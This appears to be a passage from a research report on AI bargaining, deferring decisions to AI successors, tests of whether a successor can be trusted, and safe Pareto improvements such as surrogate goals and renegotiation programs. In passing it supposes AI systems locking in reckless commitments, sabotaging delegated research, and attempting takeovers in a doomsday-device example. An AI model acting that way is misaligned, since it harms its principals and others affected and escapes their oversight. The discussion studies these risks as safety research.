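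A causal agent might also reach the critics' answer without giving up its theory. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers two boxes, one holding $1,000 and the other holding $1 million only if the predictor expected the player to leave the $1,000 behind. Causal reasoners usually take both boxes, since their choice can't change the contents. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that the player might be a simulation the predictor is running to decide what to put in the box. Leaving the $1,000 would then cause the predictor to put in the $1 million. If the player cares what the real player receives, leaving the $1,000 is worthwhile even if the chance of being the simulation is only about one in a thousand.

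The same reasoning gives Alice less protection in the blackmail example. If she is the copy that Bob is running, refusing saves the real Alice 20 units. If she is the real Alice and the threat is coming anyway, she loses an extra 30 by refusing. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if she thinks it more than 60% likely that she is the copy. The probability she should assign to this depends on anthropics, the study of what to infer from one's own existence and situation, which DiGiovanni lists as another wisdom concept.

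All of this concerns idealised agents that use their current decision theory to choose their next one. A language model might instead weigh the arguments as a philosopher does and change its mind for reasons that its current theory doesn't recognise. Researchers also disagree about how far agents' decision theories will converge. Some think decision theories resemble values, which intelligent agents need not share. Others expect most real minds to end up in one broad family of theories, though they admit that nobody has studied this well. Manifund's *acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions*, a funding request, describes it as plausible that AI systems will lean towards the causal theory for spurious reasons at a time when it matters. The case for concern is strong for a system that reasons strictly by the causal theory, but weaker for AI systems in general.

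### Which research could wait for AI assistants?

If aligned AI assistants could soon do this research much faster than people, there would be little point in people doing it now. Clifton and colleagues took this objection seriously in 2022. They advised people to put off questions that assistants will probably be able to answer, and to focus on how to use the assistants to reduce conflict.

Clifton and colleagues would still do some work before wiser AI assistants arrive. They want to keep aligned systems from locking in bad commitments and to protect discussions about bargaining that rely on AI advice. Protecting them might include telling systems not to think about some subjects at all, such as distant superintelligences. Clifton and colleagues also noted that AI systems might become misaligned beyond repair before contributing much. The wiser assistants would then never arrive, but earlier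 work might still prevent some of the worst outcomes.

DiGiovanni thought in 2023 that only some questions could safely wait, and worried about the people in charge of early systems as well as the systems themselves. Developers could lock in a bad policy before any assistant was good enough to warn them, for example by training a system to follow the Fair Policy with no other safeguards. Someone has to know enough in advance to advise against this. If developers knew how often things go wrong by default, they could also better judge how cautiously to deploy even an aligned system.

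He gave less weight to a reason based on decision theory. An aligned system might take a risk that is rational by its own standards but reckless by those of its principals. Humans disagree too much about decision theory to give a system the right one, so he suggested at least instructing it to be cautious with difficult decision-theoretic problems when it thinks it may have to act without consulting anyone. Humans would need to understand these problems to give even this modest instruction.

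These arguments justify preparing for delegation, but not trying to solve every question first. A research team could reasonably leave a long proof to a future assistant while working out now which commitments the assistant should refuse to make. How much to do before delegating is a matter of judgement, and DiGiovanni left that question to later work.

### How the Center plans to use AI assistants

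The Center on Long-Term Risk intends to delegate some of its research. The questions it would like to hand over include which attitudes to decision theory would make AI systems more or less willing to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and how much later systems' willingness will depend on the attitudes of earlier systems and people.

If the Center is right that attitudes to decision theory do not correct themselves, this plan risks letting an assistant's own attitude bias its research on them. The risk is larger when researchers ask which attitude an agent ought to have than when they ask what an agent with a given attitude would do, because in the latter case they can check the assistant's derivations.

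The Center has found informally that models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, which for now limits what it can delegate to them. It expects the range of useful tasks to grow, perhaps quickly, but sees two likely obstacles. Researchers may struggle to tell which tasks they can trust a model to do when they can't quickly verify the result, and models may lack suitable data and tools. On the first, the Center draws on an essay by Joe Carlsmith about automating alignment research, which discusses what happens when people cannot evaluate an AI system's work.

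Its planned benchmark would test models on several kinds of research task:

- finding places where a complex document uses the main ideas carelessly
- separating important objections from ones that only sound plausible
- reproducing unpublished results, including finding and fixing errors in theoretical claims
- formalising and proving results
- helping to evaluate work by other models or by human researchers

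An SPI can make an agent greedier even if the agent demands the same share whether or not its counterpart joins. For instance, the agent might demand 60% in both cases, but might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the counterpart would not join. A model that misses this subtle distinction could approve a plan that makes conflict more likely.

The Center hopes to learn which tasks it can hand over to a model completely, and when the model should check in with a person during the others. It also plans to collect arguments that look convincing but contain subtle flaws. It will keep the benchmark private for now, because companies could train models against it and so speed up progress in conceptual reasoning generally. Honest mistakes concern it more than deliberate sabotage. It may worry less about sabotage than other safety researchers would, since SPIs should benefit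 every party and a misaligned system would have no clear reason to obstruct them.

### The case for trusting successors

Deferral makes sense if a successor would decide better than the people who would otherwise decide now, even if it isn't wise in any absolute sense. That is a low standard, because very few people study these problems, experts disagree about the basic questions, and any decision people locked in now would reflect their own untested starting attitudes. DiGiovanni's "garbage in, garbage out" argument applies to human choices as well, so it doesn't support locking in a bargaining policy today.

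Successors could also include software emulations of human minds, and one proposal is to let a large population of them reflect for a long time. DiGiovanni thinks this might be better than relying on AI systems, but he points out that someone has to choose whose minds to copy. Nobody can verify who is right about a wisdom concept, so that choice could depend on who happens to hold power. Competition could also distort the process by rewarding views that help a group win, whatever their philosophical merit. He suggests that a research programme on wisdom, or norms agreed in advance, might offer some protection. Emulations therefore need careful preparation, but they remain a promising option if the technology arrives in time.

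AI systems may also become good at philosophy soon. In 2012, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a system to answer a philosophical question that its builders didn't know how to answer. He thought such questions were hard because nobody knows what procedure would produce the right answer, so extra computing power doesn't help. This is a strong objection to a program that someone writes step by step, but it is less decisive against a system that learns from examples of good argument, much as students learn philosophy without being given a procedure. However, a system can also learn to imitate good argument without improving on it, and its teachers may not be able to tell the difference.

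Finally, an aligned system could ask its principals what they want. This is probably the best protection against misunderstanding them, as long as they are alive, reachable and free to change the policy. Asking helps less when they have never considered the question. If Alice's successor asks its owner whether to give immovable opponents a probability of 5% or 50%, the owner may have no view, or may adopt whichever one the successor's explanation favours. The owner might usefully tell the successor to keep the question open, but the successor could do that only if Bob gave it time.

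### What could show that a successor deserves the trust?

Tests can't confirm that a system is right about something nobody can verify, but they can reveal clear errors, and a system that makes many of them is harder to trust with more difficult questions. Unpublished results are especially useful for testing because researchers know the answer and the model can't have memorised it. Researchers can also give a model a flawed argument and see whether it finds the flaw.

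Ruling out rare errors would take a lot of testing. If a system makes no clear mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar problems is below 1%. To be as confident that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 trials without a clear mistake. Both limits cover only mistakes that graders can recognise, and they apply to the real bargain only if the test problems resemble it.

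When a question has no agreed answer, testers can compare a model's assessments of arguments with those of human experts. Oesterheld and colleagues have built a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, which the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions as related to its own work. Agreement with experts would show that a model can follow the debate, but the model might share the experts' blind spots. A better sign would be if the model raised an objection that the experts had missed and they accepted it on reflection.

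Testers should also examine what changes a model's mind. They could reword a question without changing its substance, or have a rival make persuasive arguments that serve the rival's interests. A model that switches sides in either case would be a poor choice to entrust with a bargaining policy. The tests should include bargains in which the model can gain by committing early, since a model that is cautious when discussing bargaining in the abstract may be less cautious when it has something to lose by waiting.

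The most direct test of DiGiovanni's worry would be to give several versions of a system different views on decision theory and let them reflect separately. Developers can probably produce such versions already, since *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that a short period of training shifted one model's stated view. If the versions moved towards agreement, starting attitudes would seem to matter less than he fears, although shared training data could also explain the agreement. If they continued to disagree, whoever chose a successor's starting view would have largely determined its conclusions.

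## What would have to be committed to early so that the rest can wait?

Successors may be no better at choosing what to demand, so it would help to make a wrong choice less harmful. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are the leading proposal for this. They change what happens when bargaining fails, not the demands, so the parties could adopt one before anyone decides who should get what. But an SPI is itself a commitment, and it may work only if the parties make it early enough.

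### Aliceland and Bobbesia

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, which both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a commission of experts to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so each commission will raise an army whatever it expects the other to do. The only open question is whether to demand the desert. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

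| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments don't know what their commissions will choose, but they can change the instructions. Each tells its commission not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were war. A contract could enforce this by paying the commissioners according to the table. The commissioners still face the same four payoffs, so they should choose as before. But if both demand the desert, there are no armies to fight over it, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3.

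Each parliament's instruction has to depend on the other's giving a matching one. Otherwise Bobbesia could keep its army and invade.

In symbols, let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the game that the new instructions create. Π(Γ) is the outcome the commissions reach in Γ, and u gives each country's true payoff. Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where the inequality has to hold for every country. The parliaments therefore don't need to estimate how likely war is. If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the new instructions raise each country's average from 0.75 to 1. If both would always have demanded it, they raise it from −3 to 1.

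The certainty depends on the assumptions that the commissions ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is easier to doubt, because people respond to labels and context as well as payoffs. A commissioner might fear a pretend war less than a real one, even with the same money at stake. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context which affects the choice should count as part of the game. The theorem then still holds, but designers have to find out which contexts matter.

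*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) defines SPIs more broadly, to cover other kinds of change. A change f replaces p, the pair of programs the agents would have used, with a new pair f(p). It is an SPI if no agent does worse for any possible p, so that U(f(p)) ≥ U(p), and at least one agent does strictly better for some p.

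### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals work as decoys for threats. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests choosing a goal that initially means nothing to the agent.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives a commercial example, which I have adapted with some invented numbers. Bob threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Alice's business unless she leaves the local market. The advertisements would cost her $400, and her AI agent gives in to such threats 70% of the time. Alice then makes the agent care as much about preventing Bob from burning $100 as about preventing him from spending it on the advertisements. If Bob threatens to burn the money instead, he still has a 70% chance of success and still loses $100 if the agent refuses, but Alice no longer loses $400 when he carries out the threat.

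Bob has no reason yet to prefer the harmless threat, so the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes making it slightly more attractive to him. For example, Alice's agent could give in to a threat to burn $99 as often as to a threat to spend $100 on an advertising campaign. A larger discount could compensate Bob for the risk that her agent doesn't treat the two threats alike. But it would also slightly strengthen his position, so Alice should keep the discount small.

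The discount is hard to set in practice. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information as an obstacle, because the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is. If burning money is much cheaper for Bob than Alice realises, she may encourage him to threaten her more often.

Surrogate goals are attractive partly because one side may be able to adopt them alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a unilateral safe Pareto improvement (SPI), and give an example in which one player changes its representative's instructions while the other plays normally. They also consider the objection that a player able to commit alone could commit to whatever outcome it likes best. Such a commitment might fail if the other side is known to resist coercion, perhaps from a sense of fairness or to protect its reputation. The other side has no such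 reason to resist an SPI, which leaves it no worse off.

Researchers have tried this with language models. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. The agent could only give in or refuse. The paper compared four methods:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one
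- fine-tuning the model to answer threats to burn money as it had answered the ordinary ones
- a procedure in which separate prompts detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat and respond to the rewritten version
- the same procedure, with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting

Fine-tuning and one version of the procedure worked about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The procedure also had the fewest side effects, because it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged when it detects no surrogate threat. Prompting and fine-tuning sometimes caused strong unwanted changes in other situations. The procedure's separate prompts matter because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less willing to give in.

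The fine-tuned model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so newer models might do better. The experiment tested whether an agent can treat two threats alike. The method also requires a threatener to believe that the agent does so and switch to the harmless threat, which the experiment did not test.

### Simulated wars and renegotiation

Agents could also agree to replace a war with a simulation of it. They would bargain as they had planned, and if they failed to agree, they would honour the simulated result. In the earlier example, Alice had a 60% chance of winning a war over 100 units, and fighting was worth 40 to her and 20 to Bob. A lottery for all 100 units with the same odds is worth 60 to her and 40 to him. Neither has to demand less, but both have to accept the odds and give up the prize if they lose.

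The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat and counting coup as historical precedents. In counting coup, Plains Indian warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. Both practices benefited from a shared culture, which two AI systems from rival developers might lack.

A renegotiation program is more general. It keeps an agent's original bargaining policy and adds a rule for what to do after a conflict. If the other agent has a similar rule, each proposes one or more outcomes that both would prefer to the conflict, and they carry one out if their proposals match. Otherwise, the original policies apply.

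The Center applies this to its doomsday-device example, in which A demands a 50% share of a successor's values and B demands 80%. Each adds a rule proposing that, if their demands clash, both attempt a takeover without the device.

| | Original programs | Renegotiation programs |
|---|---|---|
| A's demand | 50% | 50% |
| B's demand | 80% | 80% |
| Result of the clash | B sets off the doomsday device | Both attempt a takeover, without the device |

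The agents' demands are unchanged and still add up to 130%, so bargaining still fails, but the failure no longer destroys everything. The agents don't have to agree on whether 50% or 80% is fair, and neither has to ask for less, which would make it easier to exploit. If only one of them has a renegotiation program, it behaves as it originally planned and the device still goes off.

A struggle for power could still be terrible for everyone else, because an SPI protects only the parties whose payoffs it includes. It guarantees those parties only an improvement on their original outcome, and the improved outcome may still be bad.

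### What each agent can secure for itself

Two agents could each want an SPI and still fail to adopt one. B might propose that A accept 30% after a clash, while A proposes a takeover struggle without the device. Both proposals are better than doomsday, but they don't match. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it looks a lot like the original bargaining problem. An agent might also refuse to take part for fear that the other side would then bargain harder.

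DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Under their assumptions, each agent has its own reason to choose a program that helps to secure a minimum payoff for both. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, and Alice's minimum is her payoff in the efficient outcome that is worst for her. Bob's minimum is defined the same way, and the pair of payoffs is called the Pareto meet minimum.

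When Alice and Bob divide 100 units, every division that uses up all 100 is efficient. The worst efficient division for either of them gives that person nothing. Each can therefore secure at least 0, which is what they would get by conceding everything, and which is far better than the minus 50 or minus 950 they would get from a fight.

The method works in three steps:

1. Each program makes its original demand. If the demands are compatible, nothing more happens.
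2. If they clash, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead. Every outcome on a list must be at least as good for both agents as the clash, and each list can depend on the other agent's program.
3. If the lists overlap, a rule fixed beforehand chooses an outcome from the overlap. If they don't, the clash goes ahead.

Alice can list every outcome in which Bob gets 0 and she gets between 0 and 100. Bob can list every outcome in which Alice gets 0 and he gets between 0 and 100. The only outcome on both lists gives each of them 0, so they walk away instead of fighting.

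Alice has little reason to leave these outcomes off her list. They matter only if Bob accepts one, and she does better under any of them than in a fight. They also give Bob no reason to provoke a fight, since he would get no more from them than by conceding everything. If she instead offered him 40 as a fallback, he might refuse every outcome that was better for her and wait for his 40.

Lists help with the selection problem because the agents don't have to propose exactly the same outcome. They still need a common rule for choosing among the outcomes their lists share, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the agents' interests don't conflict over which rule to use. An agent that prefers another rule can get the same result by changing its list, so choosing a rule is more like agreeing on a programming language.

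The lists need to be conditional because a modest fallback can displace a better one. Suppose Bob would accept either an outcome that gives Alice 30 or one that gives her 0. If she always lists both, the rule might choose the one that gives her 0. She can avoid this by listing that outcome only when she would otherwise get less than 0.

The result has two limits even if all its assumptions hold. The paper proves that agents can have beliefs that give them no reason to go beyond the minimum, so all 100 units may still be wasted. It also shows only that Alice never expects to lose by extending her list, not that she always expects to gain. The paper assumes that she prefers the longer list when the two look equally good. That seems reasonable if extending the list has no downside, but even a small one could lead her to choose the shorter list.

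### What the result assumes

The agents in the model choose their programs independently. Real agents might announce a commitment early to influence a rival, and advanced AI systems might respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't need independent choices, but the Center still has to check this. DiGiovanni and colleagues also leave open what happens when one agent moves first and its willingness to renegotiate reveals something about its strength.

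Alice must also believe that Bob won't punish her for being willing to renegotiate, meaning that if he opts out, he will treat her as he would have treated her original program. The argument for this belief is that she can withhold her fallback from anyone who bargains harder against agents that have one, so Bob would lose the fallback by trying to take advantage of it.

But Bob might check only whether she uses SPIs at all, for fear that studying her program in detail would let her influence him. If he thinks agents that use SPIs have less to lose, he might demand 70 from all of them. The 2024 paper's version of the program has a related flaw, because it offers its fallback without this condition.

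Finally, the agents need to verify what would have happened in situations that never arose, as Clippy did with Friendly. Bob has to know that Alice would have demanded 60 even if he had refused to renegotiate. The Center wants to find out whether surrogate goals avoid this difficulty. If Alice hands all her bargaining to an AI system with a surrogate goal, Bob might only need to verify that the system has this goal.

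Some SPIs need much less transparency. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the parties do. In their example, two countries claim a seaway opened by melting ice. By default, each either sends its navy or makes a diplomatic announcement. If both make announcements, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and get −10 each.

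The two countries first promise to turn each pair of choices into a particular lottery over real actions. Then, instead of acting, each country writes its choice on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. The lotteries can include actions that neither country would choose by default, such as letting one claim the whole seaway, which gives that country 8 and the other −1. The promise turns an original payoff of v into an expected payoff of 0.6v + 2.

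| Choices on paper | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The paper prints −5.5 for the last case, but its formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve with an even chance of joint control or war. The new game has the same structure as the old one, and nobody does worse in any of the cases. If the random numbers are public, anyone can check that the countries kept their promise without looking inside a decision-maker's mind.

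*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), a newer paper by the same researchers, tests how often such arrangements exist in 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Allowing the players to pay each other made SPIs of this kind much more common and more valuable. But payments also made it harder to agree on which SPI to use, because they could shift gains from one player to the other. Random games may also differ greatly from the disputes AI systems will face.

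### Protection from conflict may raise demands

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) makes everyone at least as well off if their original strategies stay the same. But agents that expect an SPI to protect them may demand more, just as people with insurance sometimes take more risks (moral hazard).

The earlier game in which Alice and Bob each either commit to 60 or wait shows how much this could matter. If a clash gives each of them −950, each commits 1% of the time in the mixed equilibrium and averages 49.9. Suppose an SPI turns the −950 into 0. If they still commit 1% of the time, the average rises to 49.995. But if they adjust to the milder penalty, they commit 20% of the time, and the average falls to 48.

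As with the earlier rule for destroying part of a rival's share, agents with accurate beliefs would do worse, but agents that badly misjudge each other would still benefit. The SPI is therefore most valuable where agents are likely to misjudge each other and where it doesn't change their demands much.

Alice's counterparts will want some assurance that she hasn't raised her demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two forms of this assurance. Under participation independence, she demands the same as she would have if Bob had declined to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, she demands the same as she would have if she had known, before choosing her demand, that Bob would decline.

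The earlier example of an SPI that makes an agent greedier satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. The table shows this example with Alice as the agent.

| What Alice believes when she sets her demand | What Bob does | Alice's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Bob will probably take part | Takes part | 60% |
| Bob will probably take part | Declines | 60% |
| Bob will decline | Declines | 50% |

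Bob's decision doesn't affect Alice's demand, so joining can't make his position worse. This is the argument for participation independence, and in the 2024 model it is enough when combined with the assumptions about beliefs. But Alice demands 60% only because she expects the SPI to soften a clash. If Bob declines and demands 50%, they fight. If she had known he would decline, she would have demanded 50% and they would have reached a deal.

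Foreknowledge independence would prevent this fight, because the possibility of an SPI would then not affect what Alice demands from agents that don't use one. The Center says that the precise argument for requiring it is less clear, though some SPI researchers consider it important. It would also be harder to achieve, because Alice would have to set her demand as though she didn't expect a protection that she had good reason to expect.

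Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe an unusual arrangement that avoids much of the problem by keeping the penalty for a clash. In one game of Chicken, each driver gets −9 from a crash, and every other outcome gives the two drivers a combined 6. The drivers write down their choices and agree that if both choose to dare, they will both swerve instead, which gives them 3 each, and each will pay 12 to an outside investor. Each still ends up with −9, so each has as much reason as before to avoid daring.

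The investor pays for this right in advance. If each driver dares one time in six, as in the mixed equilibrium, the contract is worth two thirds of a unit, which the drivers share. But the investor must not be able to influence the drivers' choices, and the drivers must not commit to anything before the sale, since they could otherwise raise the price by making a crash more likely. It's also hard to see who could be the outside investor in a conflict that threatened everyone.

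### Why a surrogate goal may have to come first

Suppose Alice's company plans to give its AI system a surrogate goal next year, but decides this year how often the system should refuse threats. The company knows that by then Bob will threaten only to burn his own money, so it will lose nothing if the system refuses. It therefore binds the system to refuse every time. This reduces Bob's chance of success to zero, from the 70% he would have had without the surrogate goal. He then has no reason to target the surrogate goal, and may threaten the business itself.

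If the system instead gets the surrogate goal before it chooses how often to refuse, it has something to lose by refusing, because it cares about burned money as much as attacks on the business. It should therefore give in about as often as it would have without the goal, and Bob can switch to the harmless threat without losing anything. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites Oesterheld's advice to adopt surrogate goals before deciding on any other commitments.

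Waiting could therefore rule out surrogate goals, even if nobody decides against them. The earlier decisions that matter may not look like bargaining, either. Oesterheld worries about someone who expects to use surrogate goals in 20 years and lets that expectation change many choices in the meantime, including how to train AI systems. Those choices may already have made the systems more aggressive by the time the goal is in place.

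How serious this is depends on whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. If participation independence is enough, some earlier bargaining decisions might do no harm, as long as they didn't depend on whether the other side took part. Timing also matters for other SPIs. If agents have less reason to join an SPI once one of them has committed, an agent that waits for its rival to move may lose the opportunity.

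A hurried commitment could do just as much damage if it locked in a faulty remedy that Alice couldn't revise. She might choose a surrogate goal that is too easy to threaten, or use a training method that makes her system pursue the goal even when nobody is threatening it. She might also adopt a renegotiation program that offers its fallback to everyone, including agents that exploit it.

Alice can attach a renegotiation program to any bargaining policy, so she could commit to the program now and let a successor choose the demand. But the successor would know that the program had made a clash less harmful, and unlike a system with a surrogate goal, it would have no new reason to avoid one. Alice might therefore also need to commit to some limit on how the successor sets its demand, which would leave less to defer.

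Even with the right order, Alice might want more than a surrogate goal. If she can bind her AI system, she could make it refuse all threats so that Bob stops making them. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the justification for SPIs, since an improvement on her original strategy isn't necessarily better than every alternative. One response is to treat the two decisions separately. Whatever she later decides about refusing threats, she is better off if any threats Bob carries out are harmless. This works only if her later decision doesn't take advantage of the earlier one, which is the same difficulty as before.

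The early commitment could therefore be quite small. The parties would settle what happens after a clash, or what a successor should count as a harm, and give some assurance that nobody will use this protection to demand more. The size of each demand, the right principle of fairness and the choice of decision theory could all wait. This commitment is narrower than the early deals on dividing future resources, because the parties don't have to agree on shares.

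### What the Center asks of developers

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants AI companies to keep SPIs possible where this takes few resources. It is not asking them to install surrogate goals now, and it does not want to push for resource-intensive or far-reaching changes to how they train their systems. It plans to write an explanation for the technical staff who make decisions about training, deployment and commitments.

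Companies can fairly easily prevent some kinds of SPI lock-out by checking their training rules and permissions for anything that would block an SPI, such as the rule against changing values without human approval. It is harder to guard against commitments that leave other parties with no reason to join an SPI, as in the example of Alice's company, because researchers still disagree about what gives agents a reason to join.

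One easy measure would be to include good material about SPIs in training data. A model trained on this material might at least suggest using an SPI before someone made an irreversible threat. The planned tests of current models would help show where knowledge of SPIs is missing.

The Center acknowledges that well-meant measures could have large harmful side effects, such as the delay to useful commitments mentioned earlier. It also thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without any help. It still favors acting because a conflict could destroy so much that it does not want to rely on this. Someone more confident in the systems, or more worried about side effects, could reasonably prefer not to intervene in training.

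Keeping the option open may also not be enough, since a conflict could break out before anyone has put an SPI in place. The Center emphasizes this less because asking developers to avoid closing off an option is less controversial than asking them to use it. But if surrogate goals work only when they come before other bargaining commitments, a company can't keep that option open indefinitely while making those commitments.
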